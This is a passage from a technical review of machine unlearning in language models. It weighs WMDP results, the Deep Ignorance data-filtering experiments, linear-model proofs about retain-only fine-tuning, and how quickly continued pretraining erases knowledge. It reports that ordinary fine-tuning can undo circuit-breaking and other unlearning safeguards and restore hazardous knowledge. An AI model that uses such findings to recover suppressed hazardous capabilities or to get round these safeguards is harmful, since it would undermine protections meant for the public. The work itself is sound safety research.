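They therefore used two stricter versions of the biology test. For the robust version, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. For the cloze version, they took the four options out of the prompt and calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, corrected for length. The most probable answer counted as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options in this format, so it can't use many of the usual tricks. The format doesn't work for questions with options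 such as "all of the above", and removing those left 1,076.

The difference matters most for models that lack the knowledge. These are the scores of three of O'Brien and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and two on text from which they had filtered the hazardous topics:

| Biology questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
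| The 405 with shortcuts | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| Robust version, 868 | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| Cloze version, 1,076 | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |

On the full set, the strongly filtered model seems to keep more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, but on the cloze version it does no better than chance. A good part of its full-set score came from shortcuts, so that score alone overstates how much of the knowledge remained after filtering.

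The 405 removed questions also test some knowledge, though. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, far more than on the robust questions. A cue such as answer length would not explain this drop, because all three models could have used it. Some of these questions are probably easy for a model that knows the subject, because the right answer stands out as the only true statement. The robust version may therefore leave out some valid tests of knowledge.

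### Models trained without the topic

The filtered models are the closest thing WMDP has to a retrained model. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained them from random weights to test whether filtering the data from the start prevents a model from learning a topic.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Training began with 500 billion tokens of web text and finished with a 50-billion-token annealing stage, which had a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. Where filtering left too little text, some of the remaining text was repeated so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

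Their filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from papers in the forget corpus. The strong filter drops every document that contains at least two of these terms. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in annealing it passes those documents to a small classifier and keeps the ones classified as harmless. On a test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents on the hazardous topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those topics.

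The full results include two more filtered models, for which the classifier also reviewed the pretraining text. "Proxy average" is the mean of the robust and cloze scores, and "general average" is the mean of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust | Cloze | Proxy average | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
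| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | With classifier (weak filter) | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| With classifier | With classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| With classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

The strong filter cut the proxy average from 39.66% to 29.90%, about two thirds of the way to chance, and lowered the general average by half a point. With the weak filter, the general average went up. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the researchers write that this left them more worried about filtering too little than too much. (None of the filtered models combines unfiltered pretraining with filtered annealing, the arrangement most like filtered continuation.)

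Differences of less than a point mean little here, because the unfiltered model's robust score varies from 42.97% to 43.55% between tables in the paper.

A target of 25% also seems too low for unlearning, because the filtered models scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions and 34% to 37% on the robust version, through some mixture of shortcuts, general biology and hazardous text that the filter missed. A model as capable as Llama 3 8B would probably score higher still if trained without the hazardous text. RMU, which lowered Llama 3 8B's score to 27.8%, therefore most likely overshot the score of a retrained model, much as gradient difference did on TOFU.

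O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the forget corpus for up to 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens. The models' WMDP scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of the material, because brief training should have restored knowledge that was only suppressed.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous facts given in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a paper's abstract along with a question about it, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

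The unfiltered model is also weak by current standards, since the researchers stopped once it passed 50% on the full biology set. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.43% on the full set and 46.28% on the cloze version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford, who tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted topic more in larger models. If that trend continues, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should be wider for a stronger pair.

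Anthropic ran a similar experiment and found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from random weights on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points) but did not significantly lower scores on MMLU, code or prose. The 2.9-point drop on WMDP is a third of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 46% of the lead on the full biology set.

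Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so filtering had little room to lower its score. Shortcuts may also account for some of the 5.8 points that remained after filtering. Their results also suggest that filters shouldn't be judged by test documents alone. The classifier that did best on their artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check on what a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. With that check, filtering slightly raised the WMDP score. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real web text.

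### Training on other text with no forget term

Researchers have rarely taken a model that still has its hazardous knowledge, trained it further with no forget term, and published its WMDP score. None of the runs described here fully tests retain-only fine-tuning.

Two are ablations on Zephyr-7B. Ling and colleagues' run with no forget weight barely changed the biology score, but its retain term could hardly have moved the weights. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) includes a similar run for a method called ELM:

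| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| ELM without its erasing loss | 64.8% | 42.7% | 58.0% |

The first row takes its biology score from Ling and colleagues and its other two scores from *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, so differences of a point may come from the test set-up. The full ELM method lowered the biology score to 29.7%, with MMLU at 56.6%. The ablation shows that ELM's other losses don't remove the knowledge by themselves. However, one of those losses is meant to keep the model's writing fluent, so the ablation wasn't plain training on retained text either.

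The closest match to the baseline is a side experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They wanted to rule out that the filtered models did badly on WMDP only because they had less training on multiple-choice questions, so they trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 practice documents from MMLU's training data (about 35.55 million tokens), which they had first filtered with the blocklist. For the unfiltered model, this was further training on text without the hazardous topics and with no forget term.

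| Model | Robust score before | Robust score after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | 45.70% | 43.57% |
| Weak filter | 33.87% | 35.83% | 44.74% | 41.58% |
| Gap | 9.68 points | 9.79 points | 0.96 points | 1.99 points |

The unfiltered model's score on the hazardous topics rose by two points. Practice with the format is a likely reason, because the filtered model improved by almost the same amount. If training on other text had reduced the unfiltered model's hazardous knowledge, the gap between the two models should have narrowed, but it hardly changed.

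This is the best published evidence about the baseline on pretrained hazardous knowledge, but it's a small test. The extra training used about one fifteen-thousandth as many tokens as the 550 billion the model had already trained on. The text was also all exam questions, which probably strengthened the model's tendency to answer exam questions. A long run on ordinary web text could have a different effect, whose size this experiment didn't measure.

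Other runs are similar but lack the necessary results or start from an unsuitable model. RWKU is a benchmark about 200 famous people whom models know from pretraining. Hu and colleagues list training on only the retain set as a baseline for RWKU, but their main results table doesn't include that baseline.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained several models on WikiText, with the same batch size and learning rate as in their attempts to teach the hazardous topics. They report the results as curves, without exact numbers. The filtered models' WMDP scores stayed the same, so WikiText evidently doesn't teach the answers. But training on WikiText quickly broke the safeguard in models that had been trained on unfiltered text and then treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on forget text. Unrelated training similarly brought back answers in the unlearned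 MUSE News models.

In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), however, models unlearned with other methods still scored well below the original model on biology and cybersecurity after training on WikiText. How much knowledge returns probably depends on the unlearning method and the length of the extra training.

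## Why training on the retained data leaves the target knowledge in place

In image classifiers, retain-only fine-tuning left most of the target knowledge intact, and the few related results for language models suggest the same. Training changes a model in response to its errors on the training data. The target model has already learned the retained data, so it makes few errors there and its weights barely change. Whatever the weights store about the forget set therefore stays in place.

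Ding and colleagues proved a version of this for linear regression, which is simple enough to check by hand. The proof explains why models forget little by default, but it can't predict how much a language model will forget, because language models differ from linear regression in several important ways.

### The proof for linear models

A linear regression model predicts an answer by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Ding and colleagues assume that the model has more weights than training examples and that the right answers follow an exact linear rule. Many settings of the weights then fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, and fine-tuning arrives at the one closest to the target model's weights.

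The target model already fits those data, so the nearest setting that fits them is the target model itself. In symbols,

fine-tuned weights = (I − P) · target weights + P · true weights

The true weights are those of the exact linear rule. P keeps the part of the weights that affects answers on the fine-tuning data, and I − P keeps the rest. Fine-tuning can change only the first part, which was already right, so anything the model learned from the forget set alone stays in the rest.

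They state two theorems, one for forgotten and retained examples that have no features in common and one for examples that share some. Both give the average squared error of each model:

| Model | Error on retained examples | Error on forgotten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with or without shared features | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained, no shared features | 0 | Average of (right answer)² |
| Retrained, some shared features | 0 | Average of (prediction from shared features − right answer)² |

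When the retained and forgotten examples share no features, the retrained model learns nothing relevant to the forgotten examples and outputs zero for all of them. It can partly predict them when the two sets share features. The fine-tuned model predicts every forgotten example correctly, however many features the two sets share.

Ding and colleagues also simulated both cases with 40 examples and 40 features, keeping 30 of the examples. They fine-tuned on anything from 1 to 29 of the retained examples, and the error on the forgotten ones stayed at zero throughout. (Forty features are not more than forty examples, but the simulated answers contained no noise, so the model could still fit them exactly.)

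### Two examples worked by hand

Suppose each example has two features. The retained example is (1, 0), with the answer 2, and the forgotten example is (0, 1), with the answer 3. Only the weights (2, 3) fit both, so these are the target model's weights.

The loss on the retained example is (*w*₁ − 2)², and its gradient is

(2(*w*₁ − 2), 0)

Both entries of the gradient are zero at (2, 3), so fine-tuning leaves the weights there and the model still outputs 3 for the forgotten example. Retraining starts from (0, 0) and raises the first weight to 2, while the second stays at 0. The retrained model therefore outputs 0 for the forgotten example, a squared error of 9.

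The second entry of the gradient is zero for any weights. If the target model had fitted the retained example badly, with weights of (2.5, 3), fine-tuning would have corrected the first weight and left the second unchanged. In any linear model, each update is a linear combination of the retained examples' feature vectors, so fine-tuning cannot change any component of the weights orthogonal to those vectors, however long it runs.

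Now suppose the forgotten example is (1, 1), with the answer 5, so it shares the first feature with the retained example. The weights that fit both examples are again (2, 3), and fine-tuning again leaves them unchanged. Retraining gives (2, 0) as before, but this model outputs 2 for the forgotten example because of the shared feature. The output is off by 3, so the squared error is again 9.

| Model | Weights | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) | Answer to (1, 1) |
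|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Retrained | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

### Other models that fit their data exactly

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) extends the argument to any model that fits its training data exactly, as long as an exact fit gives the lowest possible loss. The loss on every training example is then at its minimum, so the gradient is zero for any batch of retained data.

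The theorem also covers gradient ascent, because the gradient on the forget set is zero at an exact fit too. Gradient ascent still changes real models a great deal, probably because they fit their data only approximately, and gradient ascent increases small errors while retain-only fine-tuning reduces them. In the example, if the second weight is 3.01 instead of 3, gradient ascent on the forget set moves it further from 3 at every step. If the first weight is 2.01 instead of 2, retain-only fine-tuning moves it back to 2.

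### Weight decay is too slow to help

Most training runs include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In principle, this could remove target knowledge that the retained data leaves in place. In the example, the retained data would keep the first weight close to 2, but nothing would stop the second from shrinking towards 0, so fine-tuning would produce almost exactly the retrained model.

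The difficulty is how long this takes. *SEPS* (2025) follows the usual TOFU settings, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and weight decay of 0.01. Its optimiser, AdamW, multiplies each weight at each step by

1 − 0.00001 × 0.01 = 1 − 0.0000001

A weight that the retained data don't support loses one ten-millionth of its value per step. Halving it takes ln 2 / 0.0000001, or about 7 million steps.

Five full passes over TOFU's retained questions take 563 steps. Even if the learning rate stayed at its full value throughout, those steps would shrink the second weight only from 3 to 2.9998. WMDP runs can be even shorter. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses 125 steps and a lower learning rate.

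*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the same decay setting of 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.00003 on TOFU and 0.000003 on MUSE News. If its optimiser applies decay in the same way, halving an unsupported weight would take about 2.3 million steps on TOFU and 23 million on News.

Stronger shrinkage can work, as Jia and colleagues found when they added a penalty on the absolute size of an image classifier's weights. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each weight at every step, rather than a fixed fraction, so it can reduce weights that the retained data doesn't support to zero.

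Block and colleagues tested retain-only fine-tuning with and without a penalty on squared weights, which acts much like weight decay. In one test, they trained a small network on points from a sine curve, plus some false points at a height of 1.5 that it later had to forget. They then measured the largest gap between the network's output and the true curve. The table gives medians over 20 runs and includes their own method, MinNorm-OG:

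| Passes over the retained data | Retain-only | Retain-only with penalty | MinNorm-OG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 0.84 |

The baseline improved here, unlike in the theorem, presumably because the network didn't fit its data exactly. But the last 900 of the 1,000 passes added little. After 10 passes, the penalty had made no difference. Its advantage after 1,000 passes could be chance, because results varied a lot between runs.

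The penalty helped more clearly in a test with coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. In the retained images each digit had its own colour, and in the forgotten images the colours were swapped. A retrained network would learn to classify by colour, because colour is easier to recognise than shape. After ten passes over a tenth of the retained images, the baseline classified by colour in 73% of cases, the version with the penalty in 92%, and MinNorm-OG in 100%.

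### When fine-tuning does reach the retrained model

The argument depends on the model having enough capacity to store the forgotten example without changing its answers to the retained ones. Suppose a model has a single weight, and two examples both have the feature 1. The retained example has the answer 2, and the forgotten one has the answer 5. The model can't fit both, so training sets the weight to the average, 3.5. Fine-tuning on the retained example then moves the weight to 2, the same value that retraining without the forgotten example would give.

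Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, prove a general result of this kind for strongly convex losses. Such a loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction, so it has only one minimum, and retraining and fine-tuning both reach it if they run for long enough.

Two further facts make fine-tuning fast. Removing one of *n* examples moves the minimum by at most 2*G*/(*mn*), where *G* limits the steepness of the loss and *m* is its smallest curvature. With a large dataset, the old model is therefore already close to the retrained one. Gradient descent then closes the remaining distance at a steady rate. After *T* steps,

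distance to minimum ≤ ((*M* − *m*)/(*M* + *m*))ᵀ · starting distance

where *M* is the largest curvature. If *M* is ten times *m*, 23 steps are enough to cut the distance to 1%.

Their unlearning algorithm starts from the old model, trains it for a fixed number of steps on the remaining data, and adds random noise to the weights before releasing them. The noise hides the small distance still left to the minimum, so the result meets the ε and δ definition of unlearning. Apart from the noise, this is retain-only fine-tuning. Starting from the old model saves time when there is only one minimum to reach, but when there are many, it keeps the model at one where it still encodes the data it was meant to forget.

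Neel and colleagues also cover convex losses with flat directions by adding a penalty of (*m*/2)‖*w*‖². In the two-weight example, a penalty with *m* = 0.01 leaves a single minimum at about (1.99, 0). With the step size from their theorem, roughly 1 here, the second weight would halve every 70 steps. The usual weight decay on TOFU is just as strong, but the learning rate is about 100,000 times smaller, so halving takes 7 million steps.

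The results for image classifiers fit this dependence on spare capacity. The baseline caused the most forgetting in the small ResNet-20 and in networks that Jia and colleagues had pruned. Large language models have a lot of capacity, but their losses are not convex, so neither theory applies to them directly.

### What changes in a language model

Language models never fit their training text exactly, because several next words are plausible at most points, so even a very good model has some loss on the retained data. The closest fit is on TOFU, where Wu and colleagues' model gave the trained answers an average probability of 0.99.

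A loss above zero means that the gradient on the retained data may not be zero either. Suppose that training on the full dataset had reached a minimum of the combined loss. The gradients from the two sets would then cancel, and with *N* for the number of examples in each set,

gradient of L(*R*, *w*) = −(*N*_F / *N*_R) · gradient of L(*F*, *w*)

Lowering the retained loss would then raise the forget loss, so the first step of retain-only fine-tuning would be weak gradient ascent on the forget loss. On TOFU's 10% split, which has 400 questions to forget and 3,600 to keep, it would have a ninth of the usual strength. The same thing happens in the one-weight model. At a weight of 3.5, the retained example's downward pull exactly balances the forgotten example's upward pull, and fine-tuning removes the upward pull.

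The gradients that Cai and colleagues measured on TOFU point in similar directions, which doesn't fit this pattern. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on TOFU stops after five passes, before it reaches a minimum.

Another difference from the two-weight example is that each weight in a language model contributes to its output on many texts, whereas the second weight there served only the forgotten example. Updates from retained text will therefore also change the model's output on forgotten text. The change could weaken or strengthen the model's knowledge of that text, and no term in the retain-only loss favours weakening it.

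Catastrophic forgetting is the clearest evidence that later training can erase knowledge. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to McCloskey and Cohen and attribute forgetting in continual learning and large pretrained models to a shift in the training data.

The two-weight model can also forget in this way. Suppose it starts at (2, 3) and is trained on a new example, (1, 1), whose answer is 4. The model answers 5, and the smallest weight change that corrects this takes half a unit off each weight, giving (1.5, 2.5). Its answer to the forgotten example (0, 1) falls from 3 to 2.5, so it has forgotten a little, but its answer to the retained example (1, 0) also becomes wrong by half a unit, falling from 2 to 1.5. Training on the new example damages both answers equally because nothing in that example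 indicates which one to keep.

Catastrophic forgetting and the linear theorems are therefore compatible. A model should drift more when the fine-tuning data differ more from the mix of data it has already fitted. TOFU's retained authors make up most of the data from the target model's last round of training, so training on them again should cause little drift. BookCorpus caused much more drift in Yao and colleagues' OPT models, which had previously been trained on it only as part of a broad mix.

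Fine-tuning also changes real networks somewhat, even when the retain set is all of the original data except the removed part. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 8% of the removed class, whereas the theorem would predict no errors.

### Injected and pretrained knowledge

Ren and colleagues raise the related objection that the knowledge TOFU and MUSE inject may be easy to lose. Some of the forgetting that researchers credit to an unlearning method could then be drift that any further training would cause. Ren and colleagues don't measure this drift. A retain-only run would, but none has been published for TOFU or MUSE, so the objection remains open.

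*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the two kinds of knowledge fade at different speeds. It tested two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones. The models knew the real ones from pretraining and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning.

When NPO was applied with the same settings to both kinds of knowledge, scores on the injected knowledge dropped sharply within the first pass, while scores on the pretrained knowledge fell much more slowly. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the order was the same but the gap was smaller, partly because some methods barely worked and others ruined the model.

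None of the eight methods was retain-only fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how fast either kind of knowledge fades when a model trains only on other data. Chew and colleagues used LoRA throughout, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and they note that training all the weights might give different results. The comparison may also partly reflect repetition, because a famous landmark probably appears in far more pretraining documents than an invented one does in a fine-tuning set.

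They add a theoretical argument. For injected knowledge, a model without the target facts already exists, namely the one from before the fine-tuning, so going back to it costs nothing. (On TOFU this would also erase the retained authors. The argument doesn't count that as a cost, because it measures losses against the original model.) For pretrained knowledge, they prove that forgetting must damage other knowledge by at least

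*μγ*² / (2*K*²) − *ε*₀*γ* / *K*

Here *γ* is how far the score on the target knowledge must fall, and *K* limits how fast that score can change as the weights move. *ε*₀ limits how fast other knowledge can improve at first, and *μ* sets how quickly damage to that knowledge grows as the weights move further. The bound is positive only if *ε*₀ is small enough.

The proof assumes that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues concede is a strong assumption. The linear example violates it, since the second weight can go from 3 to 0 without affecting the retained answer. Language models probably fall between these two cases, with some facts that could be removed with little harm to other knowledge and others that are closely tied to useful knowledge.

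If pretrained knowledge also fades more slowly than injected facts under retain-only fine-tuning, a baseline that fails to remove the injected facts in TOFU and MUSE would very likely fail on pretrained knowledge too. Success on these benchmarks would be weaker evidence, because the baseline might have succeeded only because the model had learned the facts recently.

### Clearing the unused weights first

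Since fine-tuning doesn't change the weights for features that occur only in the forgotten examples, the linear argument also suggests removing those weights separately. Ding and colleagues zero them before fine-tuning and prove that this works in their setting. In the two-weight example, this turns (2, 3) into (2, 0), which is the retrained model.

In the version where the forgotten example is (1, 1), it shares the first weight with the retained example, (1, 0). Keeping that weight gives (2, 0) again. Clearing it as well gives (0, 0), and fine-tuning on (1, 0) then has to relearn the 2, which is easy here because fine-tuning uses all the retained data. If it used only a sample, the model might never recover some of what it had lost. Their third theorem formalizes this, and they conclude that shared features should be kept.

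In a real network, nobody can list which weights belong to which features. Their practical method, retention-based masking, estimates this from gradients. Weights with a large gradient on the retained data count as important to those data and stay fixed. The other weights, half of the network in their experiments, are free to change. An earlier method called SalUn does the reverse, selecting the weights with a large gradient on the forget set. (At an exact fit, every gradient on the retained data would be zero and the mask could not rank the weights, so the method relies on the imperfect fit that the theorems rule out.)

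The method also departs from the theorem by training the free weights instead of setting them to zero. It trains them simultaneously on the retained data and on the forgotten images with random wrong labels. This gives the method a forget term, so the improvement over the baseline can't all be due to the mask.

On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified 99.98% of a removed class after retention-based masking and 99.78% after SalUn. Both methods train on wrong labels, which could account for nearly all of these errors. When the removed images were chosen at random, the error rates were 3.24% and 2.38%, compared with 5.80% for the retrained model. In theory, the retention-based mask should better preserve accuracy on the retained data. After class removal, that accuracy was 99.69% with the retention-based mask and 99.47% with SalUn, but the difference is no larger than the variation between runs.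 On CIFAR-100, both methods had a test accuracy of about 69% after removing random images, compared with 74.6% for retraining.

MinNorm-OG stays closer to the theory and never uses the forget set. It computes which changes to the weights would alter the model's outputs on a sample of retained examples. It then shrinks the weights in all other directions, takes an ordinary training step on the retained data, and repeats. In the two-weight example, only the first weight affects the retained output, so the method shrinks only the second. This is like weight decay that is strong enough to have an effect but is applied only in directions that don't change the outputs on the retained sample.

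Block and colleagues tested the method only on image tasks and small networks. On a language model, the result would depend heavily on the retain set. If that set were a small stand-in such as WikiText, the method could also shrink weights that store useful knowledge missing from WikiText, because no example in the set would depend on them.

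## What the baseline says about continuing pretraining on filtered text

Suppose a company wants to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a language model it has already released. Training a replacement on filtered text would cost about as much as the original did. It would be cheaper to continue pretraining the old model on text without the biology (filtered continuation), but the results for retain-only fine-tuning seem to count against this plan. If further training on retained data removes little, filtered continuation shouldn't make the old model equivalent to one never trained on the topic.

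Fine-tuning on retained data and continuing pretraining on filtered text both start from weights that already hold the unwanted knowledge, and neither has a loss term that acts on it. But they differ in ways that affect forgetting, including the amount of training. The 50-billion-token annealing stage of the Deep Ignorance models, about 9% of their training, gives an idea of how large a serious filtered continuation is.

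| | Retain-only fine-tuning on TOFU | Deep Ignorance annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 6 to 63 within the compute limit, 563 for five full passes | About 11,900 |
| Text per update | 32 short questions and answers | About 4.2 million tokens |
| Text that is new to the model | None | At least half |
| Text about the target | None | Whatever the filter misses |

(The last annealing checkpoint that EleutherAI released is step 11,921, which gives the 4.2 million tokens per update.)

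The learning rate differs too. TOFU's is 0.00001. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 0.000237 for OLMo-7B, an open model about the same size as the Deep Ignorance models, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Each OLMo-7B update could therefore move the weights much further than a TOFU update.

New text may matter even more. Fine-tuning on retained data changes the target model little, partly because the model already fits that data. It doesn't already fit text it wasn't trained on. The failure of a few hundred small updates on familiar text to cause forgetting is therefore weak evidence about the effect of 12,000 large updates on mostly unfamiliar text. Studies of what models forget over long training runs are a better guide.

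### How fast memorised examples fade

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) planted made-up examples in training data, later stopped using them, and measured how long an attacker could still detect them. One of their tests has the same form as retain-only fine-tuning. They trained a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings plus planted examples, each repeated 20 times. After 50,000 steps, they dropped the planted examples and kept training on the other recordings.

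"Exposure" measures how easily an attacker can guess the planted example, and each extra point halves the number of guesses needed. It fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps and to about 2 after another 40,000, only slightly higher than for examples the model had never trained on. So training on retained data can gradually undo memorisation if it continues for tens of thousands of steps while the model is still learning.

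They also planted strings of random tokens in the training data of a small language model. Exposure returned to the level of guessing within 10,000 steps, but it had only reached about 2, so the model had memorized little.

Repetition greatly slowed forgetting. The attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for images that an ImageNet classifier had trained on ten times, but it fell below 70% within 200 steps for images the classifier had trained on once. Examples planted just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate were also forgotten more slowly than examples planted after it. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so continuing to train a released model at its final, low rate would probably erase less than raising the rate again.

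"Forgotten" here means that an attacker can no longer detect that the model was trained on the example. Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the exact order of the training data can simulate the run with and without the example and still tell the two models apart.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested how long a model benefits from having trained on benchmark questions. They measured training length in multiples of the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 2.5 billion tokens for their 124-million-parameter model. During the second multiple, they added benchmark questions to the training data, with up to 144 copies of each. After one further multiple of clean text, the model still did better on the added questions, even those with only four copies, than on others, but this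 advantage was gone after five.

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one multiple is 138 billion tokens. Five multiples are 690 billion, more than the entire training of a Deep Ignorance model, while the 50-billion-token annealing stage is about a third of one multiple. Scaling up like this is rough, but Bordt and colleagues found some support for it. When they stretched the forgetting curve of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model by the ratio of the two models' sizes, it closely matched the curve of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

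The experiment on OLMo-7B is the closest in size to a real run of continued pretraining on filtered text. Training on each benchmark question four times raised the model's accuracy on those questions by 17 points on average. After 25,000 more steps of ordinary pretraining, or roughly 100 billion tokens at OLMo's usual batch size, the model had lost 87% of that gain, leaving about two points.

Weight decay also shrinks weights faster in pretraining than in TOFU fine-tuning, where halving an unsupported weight would take 7 million steps. With OLMo's learning rate at 500 billion tokens and a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, it would take about 29,000 steps. Over 11,900 steps, an unsupported weight would shrink by at most a quarter, and by less if the learning rate fell during those steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget examples faster than weight decay alone would predict,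 so weight decay can't be the only cause of forgetting.

### Facts fade quickly at first, then slowly

Chang and colleagues directly tracked knowledge of facts, which differs somewhat from memorisation of test questions. They resumed pretraining from checkpoints of OLMo-7B and inserted short passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, and others appeared in ten different wordings. They then continued training on ordinary text for 1,500 steps.

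They tested each fact by the probability the model gave to the phrase that completes a sentence. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some were rewordings, and some required the model to combine several facts. The log-probability of the right phrase jumped after each appearance of the passage and then sank. The share of the gain that the model lost between steps *t*₁ and *t*₂ was roughly

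share lost ≈ *a* · log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁)

with *a* mostly around 0.2. (They don't give the base of the logarithm, but base 10 fits their other figures.) Each tenfold increase in the number of steps therefore costs the model about a fifth of what it had gained. This is not a steady half-life, because each further loss takes much longer than the one before.

Their fitted curves give estimates for a run of any length. In this table, the last column converts their own estimates into tokens, and the two before it follow from the same curves:

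| Test sentence and how the passages appeared | Tokens before the facts appeared | Half the gain gone after | Gain left after 50 billion tokens | All gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence, identical passages | 500 billion | 1.0 billion | 8% | 105 billion |
| Reworded sentence, varied passages | 500 billion | 0.6 billion | 6% | 87 billion |
| Combined facts, varied passages | 500 billion | 0.4 billion | 18% | 760 billion |
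| Exact sentence, identical passages | 1.5 trillion | 1.2 billion | 18% | 390 billion |
| Reworded sentence, varied passages | 1.5 trillion | 1.2 billion | 16% | 300 billion |
| Combined facts, varied passages | 1.5 trillion | 0.6 billion | 13% | 250 billion |

The figures for when half the gain is gone are fairly solid, since the measurements cover about 6 billion tokens. The other figures extrapolate well beyond that. Taken at face value, they suggest that continuing pretraining for as long as the Deep Ignorance annealing stage would remove most, but not all, of what a model had gained from ten recent passages about a subject.

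The slower forgetting at the later checkpoint comes from its lower learning rate. When Chang and colleagues used the same constant rate for every checkpoint, forgetting was at least as fast at later checkpoints as at earlier ones in most tests.

Batch size also affects how quickly a model forgets. With batches a sixteenth of the size, the estimated point of complete loss came after only 2 to 9 billion tokens, partly because smaller batches mean more updates for the same amount of text. For the exact sentences at the 500-billion-token checkpoint, complete loss took about 11,000 updates with small batches and 25,000 with large ones. Two models that continue pretraining on the same number of filtered tokens could therefore forget very different amounts.

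### Why a whole topic is harder to lose

These experiments are encouraging for filtered continuation, but they track individual examples and facts that appeared only a few times, while hazardous biology is a large body of knowledge that appears throughout a web corpus. Jagielski and colleagues similarly point out that a model can forget the details of particular training examples and still do well on data of that kind.

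*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tracked how a model forgot single batches of ordinary text that it trained on at nine points in its pretraining. The loss on each batch was lowest about 25 steps afterwards, then slowly rose towards that of a model that had never trained on the batch. That other model had still trained on plenty of similar text, so a model whose loss returns to the same level has lost what was specific to the batch but not its knowledge of the subject.

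Repetition over a long period also makes knowledge more durable. Bordt and colleagues found that their models best remembered examples repeated throughout training, even compared with examples that appeared near the end. A model would have learned much of what it knows about biology through such repetition.

Another problem is that the filter misses some relevant documents. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model retains a fact if the fact reappears in training before the gain from the previous exposure has faded. If the Deep Ignorance blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in the real corpus, as it did in a test set, the average gap between appearances of a fact would be fifty times longer. A fact that used to appear once per billion tokens would still appear once per 50 billion, which is sooner than any of the estimates of complete loss with OLMo's normal batch size. Models trained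 from random weights learned little about the topic from the documents the filter missed, but these experiments don't show whether those documents would be enough to maintain knowledge a model already has.

*Revisiting the Past* includes a small test of continued training on unrelated text. It trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on all the TOFU authors, then on about 20 million tokens of C4, a collection of web pages. The reference model was trained on only the retained authors before the same C4 training.

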